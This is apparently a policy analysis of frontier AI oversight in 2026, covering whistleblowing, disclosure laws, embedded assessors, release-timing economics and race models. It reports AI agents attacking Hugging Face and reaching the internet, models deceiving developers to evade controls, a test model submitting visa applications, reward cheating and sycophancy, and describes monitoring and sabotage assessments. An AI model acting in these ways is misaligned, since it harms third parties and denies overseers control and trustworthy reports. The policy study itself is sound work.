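Legal rights are of little use to employees who don't know about them. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former staff and contractors interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system. In an anonymous survey, one person wrote that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than outright dismissal.

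AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how many answered its survey, so its findings show that these worries exist but not how common they are. AIWI also campaigns for stronger protections, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk to it.

AIWI designed a larger survey with Coventry University. In June 2026 it was open to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. Every question is optional, including the one about who employs them. AIWI tries to exclude impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

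Anonymity should make the answers more candid, but the staff who choose to respond may not be typical. Suppose 250 of a company's 1,000 staff distrust its reporting channel. If a fifth of them answer the survey, but only one in 25 of the others do, AIWI would receive 50 replies from staff who distrust the channel and 30 from the rest. Distrustful staff would make up 63% of respondents but only 25% of the company. The share of each company's staff who replied would help readers judge this risk.

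Companies could do more to explain their whistleblowing systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) rated eight companies and gave each of them zero for training staff and investigators. Three received ten points for explicitly protecting people who report breaches of a safety framework, and the other five received none. The scores measure the quality of the policies and do not show whether employees believe them.

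SB 53 should at least make more employees aware of their rights. Developers must either display a notice at work or send covered employees a written one each year and make sure they acknowledge it. Building trust will be harder. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took the company's whistleblowing training.

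## Proposals for disclosure, outside assessors and waiting periods

Whistleblower laws help outsiders only when an employee is willing to take a risk. Lawmakers and developers have also proposed ways to have safety information disclosed routinely. The mildest proposals would require a developer to publish what it tested. Stronger ones would bring outside assessors into the company, and the strongest would let someone else decide when the company may train, use or release a model.

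### What developers must publish

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card, no law set a deadline for the card. California and the European Union have since set deadlines, and New York's RAISE Act will add more in January 2027. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington research organisation CSIS sees "signs of an emerging consensus" around published safety frameworks.

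| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Public safety framework; public report by the day of release | Public safety framework and information about each model | Safety framework and model report, sent to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
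| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks in their release reports and to describe any part outside evaluators played. The EU's code requires more detail for the regulator but less for the public. The AI Office gets the full report, sometimes up to 15 working days late, while the public gets a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

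For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which neither state law allows.

New York nearly went further with a bill, passed by its legislature in June 2025, that would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called the bill "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, although it covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to SB 53, and they dropped the ban.

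### What these laws miss

The RAISE Act shares SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which is ten times the EU's. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as the laws do, neither law requires a release report for those models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less careful company could use the same gap to publish nothing.

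SB 53 also exempts a developer that shares a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which protects ordinary outside testing. A company could try to claim the exemption for a public release labelled "experimental", as Google's was, but a court might not accept that millions of users were evaluators.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, let alone the dozens of other incidents that California says the company never made public. The state's first anonymised summary of these reports is not due until January 2027.

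An early dispute showed that promises companies write for themselves can be hard to enforce if the wording is vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for hacking ability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not applied. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

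By December 2026, the EU had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on much older laws.

Developers worry that detailed reports will help attackers. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security, as long as they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. This compromise seems workable for most findings. For example, Anthropic could report that Mythos Preview had written 181 working exploits for Firefox without publishing the exploits themselves.

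A more awkward complaint is that hardly anyone can use these reports. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary, the report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but treats only misalignment formally. A hospital choosing a chatbot won't read all of that, but a specialist can. The people who rely on the model then need only the specialist's verdict, provided the specialist can check the company's evidence.

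### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four commitments. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems;
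- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator check the same things;
- have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and oversee the work.

The accord covers release and also training, the stage at which OpenAI's July failures happened. But it doesn't require a company to delay anything or the auditor's findings to be made public.

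Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The accord's text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had published a coalition's letter to the Senate objecting to arrangements of this kind. The signatories argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits against standards set by the government.

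The government later applied some pressure. In October, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

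In December the six companies accepted deadlines for these steps. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards and should aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had checked a model.

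### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI presents its embedded assessments, announced on 16 November, as part of keeping the accord. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside evaluators need to work inside the company. Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, and no test that late could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator can't learn about those by questioning the model.

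The four organisations have quite different jobs. The table draws on their own announcements and on OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Embedded researchers | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
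| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, training and test records, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, with a handful of models | One report, on released models only |

METR has the most freedom within its subject, since it can set its own priorities and run its own experiments on the training run. Apollo will test specific claims, such as that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. These claims are better to test than the general claim that a model is safe, because evidence could disprove them.

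If an assessor and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or straight to the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, which is a real safeguard if the directors read them and act. However, every step of the appeal stays within OpenAI, and no outside arbitrator can order the company to grant access.

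Interviews with employees are more restricted. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. NPR reports that Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees are the people who tell assessors what they are missing. She also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

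Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If these rules had applied in July 2026 and an employee had told Apollo that a team had seen agents reaching the internet in May, Apollo could have looked for logs confirming this. If it couldn't find them and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could have published only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

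There is a reasonable case for attestation, since employees can be mistaken and a public report shouldn't rest on a misunderstood casual remark. But the rule most restricts the evidence that outsiders most need. According to Duball, the New York Times used company emails to show that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. Assessors who can't search messages will struggle to find out what managers knew.

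OpenAI may also ask assessors to redact confidential information. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), assessors can explain publicly how the limits placed on them affect their work, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce accepted a stricter condition and cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model of this kind. If Transluce discovered a similar danger in such a model, it could tell the board committee but not the public or Hugging Face.

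OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies its computing and approves its staff. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looked much like contract work. Goodfire may still find and fix serious faults, but its findings should carry less weight than an audit.

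### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR, one of OpenAI's four assessors, had by then reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines of a later draft METR had seen. In May, METR (2026) did the same for a section on automated research. Both times, it published a list of the differences between its reviews of the two versions.

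On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

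Outside assessors can test how capable a model is by giving it hard tasks, but testing whether a capable model would behave well when it mattered is much harder. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a reassuring verdict weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low, and that METR would reach a reassuring verdict 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were not. The verdict should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 86%.

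The review also relied on examples that Anthropic had withheld from its 186-page public report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for outside access, but METR had that access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redaction hid anything important to its conclusions. This simple statement lets readers rely on METR's judgment of the redactions rather than the companies'. Outside assessments can also influence people who don't read them. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation.

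### Government testing before release

None of these assessors can stop a release. The US government took a small step in that direction in May 2026, when it signed agreements with more developers that let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June executive order added a 30-day review window for models with strong hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials had other ways to apply pressure, as the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 that month showed.

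In August the White House settled on a framework for these reviews with the largest companies and declined to publish it (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller laboratories were unhappy (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Keeping particular test questions secret is sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass them. But publishing the rules for who must submit a model, and when, would not help attackers, and keeping those rules secret gives an advantage to the companies that took part in the talks.

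Reviews also require enough staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) warns that a requirement to pass government tests "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If five companies each released flagship models at the average rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and every review took 30 days, CAISI would have about four reviews under way at any time. If it were understaffed, it would have to delay safe models or approve dangerous ones without adequate review.

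### Amodei's waiting period

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between finishing a much stronger model and letting it help build the next one. The wait would apply to internal use and training, not to release. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

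A fixed waiting period lengthens the development cycle by a larger proportion as development speeds up. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build each generation and can do nothing towards the next one during the wait. Waiting 60 to 90 days would make the cycle a third to a half longer. If AI help then cut the building time to 60 days, the same wait would make the cycle two to two and a half times as long. However fast building became, the developer could produce at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The actual delay would be smaller, because staff could carry on working with the previous model.

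The effect of a waiting period depends largely on what counts as "much stronger". If regulators compared each model only with the one before it, a developer could split a large advance into five small ones and never wait. They could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would be writing rules that keep out competitors. This complaint is partly fair, because an assessment that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. The waiting period, however, could help competitors catch up, since only a company at the frontier would have to wait.

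The most serious objection is that those rivals include Chinese companies. The best downloadable model in Raschka's December estimate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of the three-month American lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed. That is probably too pessimistic, because American companies also have stronger unreleased models, and some Chinese progress comes from copying published American advances, which the wait would also delay. But the wait would recur with each generation of models, so the lost time would add up. Amodei's proposal looks much safer with an international agreement than without one, and checking compliance would require the tools that the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked governments to develop.

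### OpenAI's limits on capability

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the statement as a call for standards that keep people "in control of the future". Developers would agree on a series of limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. A capability limit applies during training, because a company could break it without releasing the model.

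Any such limit needs a measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the successive words of a passage, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, whereas benchmarks become useless once models score close to 100%. OpenAI had already released figures for its own models, and Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign.

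Kaplan replied for Anthropic in a post on 4 December. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could make a model spread half of its probability thinly over nonsense words. This would halve the probability of every correct word and double the perplexity from 4 to 8, but the model's first choice of word would stay the same.

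An outside assessor with access to the model could probably catch that trick. Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. He argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit could therefore steer developers towards the kind of training in which OpenAI had seen cheating increase that summer. Perplexity might still be useful as one warning sign among several, but it shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether a training run may continue.

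### The bills in Congress

By December there were three serious bills that would let the US government block dangerous models through a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None is law, and Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
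| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Needs approval in advance | Must meet government standards; government can block it |
| Internal use | No comparable testing rule described | No comparable testing rule described | Tests come first |
| Training | No growth limits described | No growth limits described | Government can limit the growth of capabilities or the resources used |

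MONITOR would mainly require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. It would have given someone the authority to reject GPT-4o's launch date, but it would have less effect on a research model that a company never planned to sell. SAFE AI is the only one of the three that directly addresses AI systems building their successors. It would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research.

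Limits on resources may be weaker than they sound. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a company could stay within a computing limit and still advance quickly.

Supporters of independent verifiers expect competition to keep the quality of their work high. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this model, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world outcomes. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent. They would also see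 every company's commercial secrets, so they would need strong protection against theft.

SAFE AI would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a much clearer claim. Liability applies even where the regulator has no test for a fault, and it makes the company that chose the risk pay for the harm. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus to expect "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products, so the prospect of lawsuits already has some effect on how companies assess their risks.

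The bills have become more demanding since the summer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act of July, a bipartisan bill that would have replaced differing state rules with national ones. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to replacing the state rules and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

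An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concludes that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought that overriding the states made it harmful on balance. Developers are right that following several sets of rules costs more than following one, but the states' rules are similar enough that this is a weak reason to give up laws already in force for a federal system that doesn't exist yet.

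None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. SAFE AI has one Republican backer. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised version.

SAFE AI's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about 29 flagship models in that time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A new agency would need time to hire and write standards, but Congress could require simpler measures, such as incident reports and access for evaluators, within weeks.

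## When testing on the public pays: models of release timing applied to the cases

Anyone who can delay a release, whether a chief executive or a regulator, has to decide when a delay would do more good than harm. A simple calculation shows what that depends on, and economists have built more elaborate versions of it.

### A rule for release timing

Suppose a new AI model brings the public a benefit of B each week. With probability p it has a serious fault, which does harm of H each week until the developer finds and fixes it after t weeks of public use. The developer could first test the model for another T weeks and would find the fault, if there is one, with probability q.

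If the developer releases at once, the expected harm is p × H × t. Testing first prevents a share q of that harm but costs the public T weeks of benefit, so it is better when

p × q × H × t > B × T

In an invented example, one model in ten has a serious fault (p = 0.1), a four-week test catches 60% of these faults (q = 0.6), a fault does 50 times as much harm in a week as the model does good (H = 50B), and public use exposes the fault in two weeks (t = 2). The test prevents 0.1 × 0.6 × 50B × 2 = 6B of expected harm, while the four-week delay loses 4B of benefit, so the test is worth running. If public use would expose the fault in half a week, the test would prevent only 1.5B of harm, and it would be better to release at once. The two options are equal when public use takes about nine days to expose the fault.

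If the developer receives the whole benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm, then even in the first case it counts only 1.2B of prevented harm against a loss of 4B, so it releases too early. It would run the test only if it expected public use to take nearly seven weeks or more to expose the fault. The developer's interest conflicts with the public's for any fault that takes between nine days and seven weeks to find.

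The public and the developer also favor different lengths of testing. If each week of testing has a 20% chance of catching a fault that earlier weeks missed, four weeks catch about 59%. The first week prevents 2B of expected harm and the fourth about B, so the public should want roughly four weeks. The developer that bears a fifth of the harm values even the first week at 0.4B, less than the B it gives up by testing that week, so it would not test.

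B is easy to overestimate. If people can keep using an older model during the test, B is only the new model's advantage over the old one. For a minor update, that advantage may be very small.

A small trial can do better than either releasing immediately or testing first. With the same numbers, an immediate release causes 10B in expected harm. Testing first leads to a loss of 8B, made up of 4B in lost benefit and 4B in harm from faults the test misses. If the developer released the model to 1% of users for two weeks, and the trial was certain to expose any fault, the total loss would be about 2.1B. Even if the trial exposed the fault only half the time, the loss would be about 7.1B. A trial works less well for rare faults, because a small group of users may produce too few complaints for the developer to notice.

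### When harm is irreversible

The rule assumes that the harm stops when the developer fixes the fault. But if the developer has published the model's weights, people can keep using the copies they have after the fault is found. Suppose they do so for a year. The harm then lasts 52 weeks even if someone finds the fault on the first day, and the same four-week test prevents 156B of expected harm. Quick detection, which was the main argument for releasing early, hardly reduces the harm in this case.

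Harm can also be permanent even when the developer can withdraw the model, since a rollback prevents further deaths but doesn't reverse those that have already happened. The rule can include such harm only if someone puts a price on it, and the answer then depends almost entirely on that price. If the harm from a catastrophe has no upper limit, following the rule means testing for as long as the test might still find something, which gives developers little help in choosing a release date.

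### Learning by waiting or by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology. Productivity grows faster with the new technology than with the old one, but the new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The key assumption is that society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology, because each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming.

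The best policy is then to adopt the technology gradually, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. In one example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

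In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less and permanent damage matters more. When the possible damage is small, though, faster growth speeds up adoption in the sectors concerned. The example is about whole industries and an assumed 20-year wait for a disaster, so it can't be used to decide how many weeks to test a chatbot.

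*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption about learning, that harm is discovered only through use. In the paper's two-period model, the chance of discovering harm in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it turns out to be harmful, damage of 5. Benefits in the second period count for 90% of their value. If there is a 30% chance that the technology is harmful, releasing it to everyone loses 0.5 on average in the first period. But society also learns from the release whether the technology is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is safe and society keeps using it, which adds 0.63 on average in the second period. The total is positive, so society should release the technology to everyone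 even though it expects a loss in the first period.

If people cannot stop using the technology once they adopt it, the conclusion reverses under the same numbers, and society should release it to nobody. Reversibility therefore matters as much in this model as in the simple rule.

The two papers differ mainly in q, the chance of finding a fault before release. Acemoglu and Lensman in effect assume waiting can reveal the danger without any users. Gans assumes it can't, which makes q zero, so a delay postpones the benefits of release without revealing anything about the danger. When Gans replaces learning through use with learning in a laboratory, the argument for speeding up adoption disappears.

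Neither assumption fits every fault. A developer can measure a model's hacking ability without releasing it, but it is much harder to simulate a lonely person's conversations with a chatbot over several months. Gans writes that laboratory tests are weakest where AI interacts with human behaviour, such as in education and social media. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn about some dangers, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an opinion article, Gans also recommends small-scale experiments, so the practical advice differs less than the two models do.

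Altman's view resembles the assumption in Gans's model. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), he said that AI's risks were real and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". That claim is too strong, since OpenAI could have tested for several of the faults it found through release.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that a regulator cap how far a technology can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how far its interests differ from society's. The proof assumes that expansion is irreversible. For a chatbot, the cap might limit the number of users. This would be a staged release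 in which someone other than the developer approves each step, much as the neutral release board proposed by Stanford researchers would.

### Why liability may not be enough

One possible correction is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. In the example above, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would value the four-week test at 6B and run it. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this correction works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

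If a fully liable developer sincerely believes that the chance of a serious fault is 2% instead of 10%, it values the test at 0.02 × 0.6 × 50B × 2 = 1.2B, the same as if it bore only a fifth of the harm. Liability makes a developer take other people's losses into account, but it doesn't correct overconfidence. A company may also be unable to pay for a very large disaster, so beyond some point more harm would cost it nothing.

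Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a system is safe enough for immediate release or needs a trial with a limited number of users. Based on the trial results, it then approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer really believes, because it limits the number of users directly.

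They also assume that small trials are informative. If a million users would reveal the risk with certainty, then under one version of their formula 10,000 users would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and 250,000 would have a 50% chance. In Gans's model, a trial with a hundredth of the users at full adoption would have only a 1% chance. The case for releasing to everyone is weaker when a smaller trial can reveal the risk.

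Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited release that generates information about risks. The example fits only partly, because Glasswing was also meant to give defenders a head start, and no regulator had to approve what came next.

Their analysis also covers people who don't notice that a product is harming them. These users keep paying full price, so the developer loses no sales and has even less reason to test. This fits GPT-4o's flattery well, because users often gave flattering responses a thumbs-up.

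The proposal depends heavily on the regulator's judgment. Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by the regulator's beliefs about risk, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, their "optimal" policy will block useful products. Their conclusion has also changed since the paper's first version, in which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that mandatory testing or regulatory approval was not enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best result when tests were cheap. The later version gives more weight to disagreement about risk. In practice, a government could use trials for dangers it can foresee and liability for the rest.

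### What competition adds

Competition raises the private cost of waiting. In the earlier example, each week of delay costs the public B. Suppose the developer also expects to lose customers worth 2B to a rival each week. The developer would then count the cost of a four-week test as 12B. Because the test prevents only 6B of harm, even a developer that paid for all the harm and judged the risk correctly would skip it. Most of the extra 8B is not a loss to society, because the customers who leave still get a useful product from the rival.

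*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme race, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can move ahead by choosing a lower s. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

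When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. Here n is the number of teams, μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, and e is the teams' enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning and 1 if that would be as bad for it as a disaster. If μ and e are both 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity reduces these chances to zero and 60%.

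Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams and the same starting values, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The result concerns information about who is ahead, so it is not an argument against publishing safety tests. But rivals can also learn who is ahead from the benchmark scores in a system card. The model leaves out learning from earlier releases and assumes a single winner, so it describes a race to one decisive system better than the monthly competition between chatbots.

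Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same idea to three companies developing AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Using figures from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Gan assumes that companies that race complete the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then calculates that under a common rule limiting how much computing they devote to making AI more capable, the same stage would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

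Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially. This partly supports Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, though a lone pause still does some good in Gan's model. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves companies free to choose their speed, so it doesn't slow the race in that model.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, so there would be nothing to race for. This is compatible with the apparently contrary result from Armstrong and colleagues, which is about knowing that a rival is ahead rather than having everything the rival knows. Real companies publish late and keep a lot secret, and Gan acknowledges that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

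### Consent, containment and the ability to stop

Economic models add up gains and losses across everyone, so a small convenience for hundreds of millions of people could outweigh serious harm to a few who never agreed to take part. Medical researchers are not allowed to reason this way about experiments on people.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, and he sets out 16 conditions for doing it responsibly. He starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects. By the time people understand them, the technology may be too widely used to change easily.

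Van de Poel argues that people should know about the experiment, be able to influence it and be able to withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body should approve it. He doesn't require every affected person's consent, because that would give each of them a veto and because nobody can give informed consent to risks that are still unknown. Accepting a chatbot's terms of use does not meet Van de Poel's conditions, and it does nothing for someone whose photograph another user uploads.

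The conditions on containment require developers to limit risks as far as reasonably possible and to expand deliberately, so that they learn of a fault before it can do widespread harm. The experimenters must also be able and willing to stop. A developer that has published its weights may want to stop but be unable to. xAI could switch off Grok's image tool but took 16 days to block the worst requests.

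Two other conditions go beyond the timing rule. First, developers should use every other reasonable means of learning about the risks before they experiment on society, whereas under the timing rule they can skip a useful test if public use would be quicker. Second, vulnerable people should be excluded, specially protected or particularly likely to benefit.

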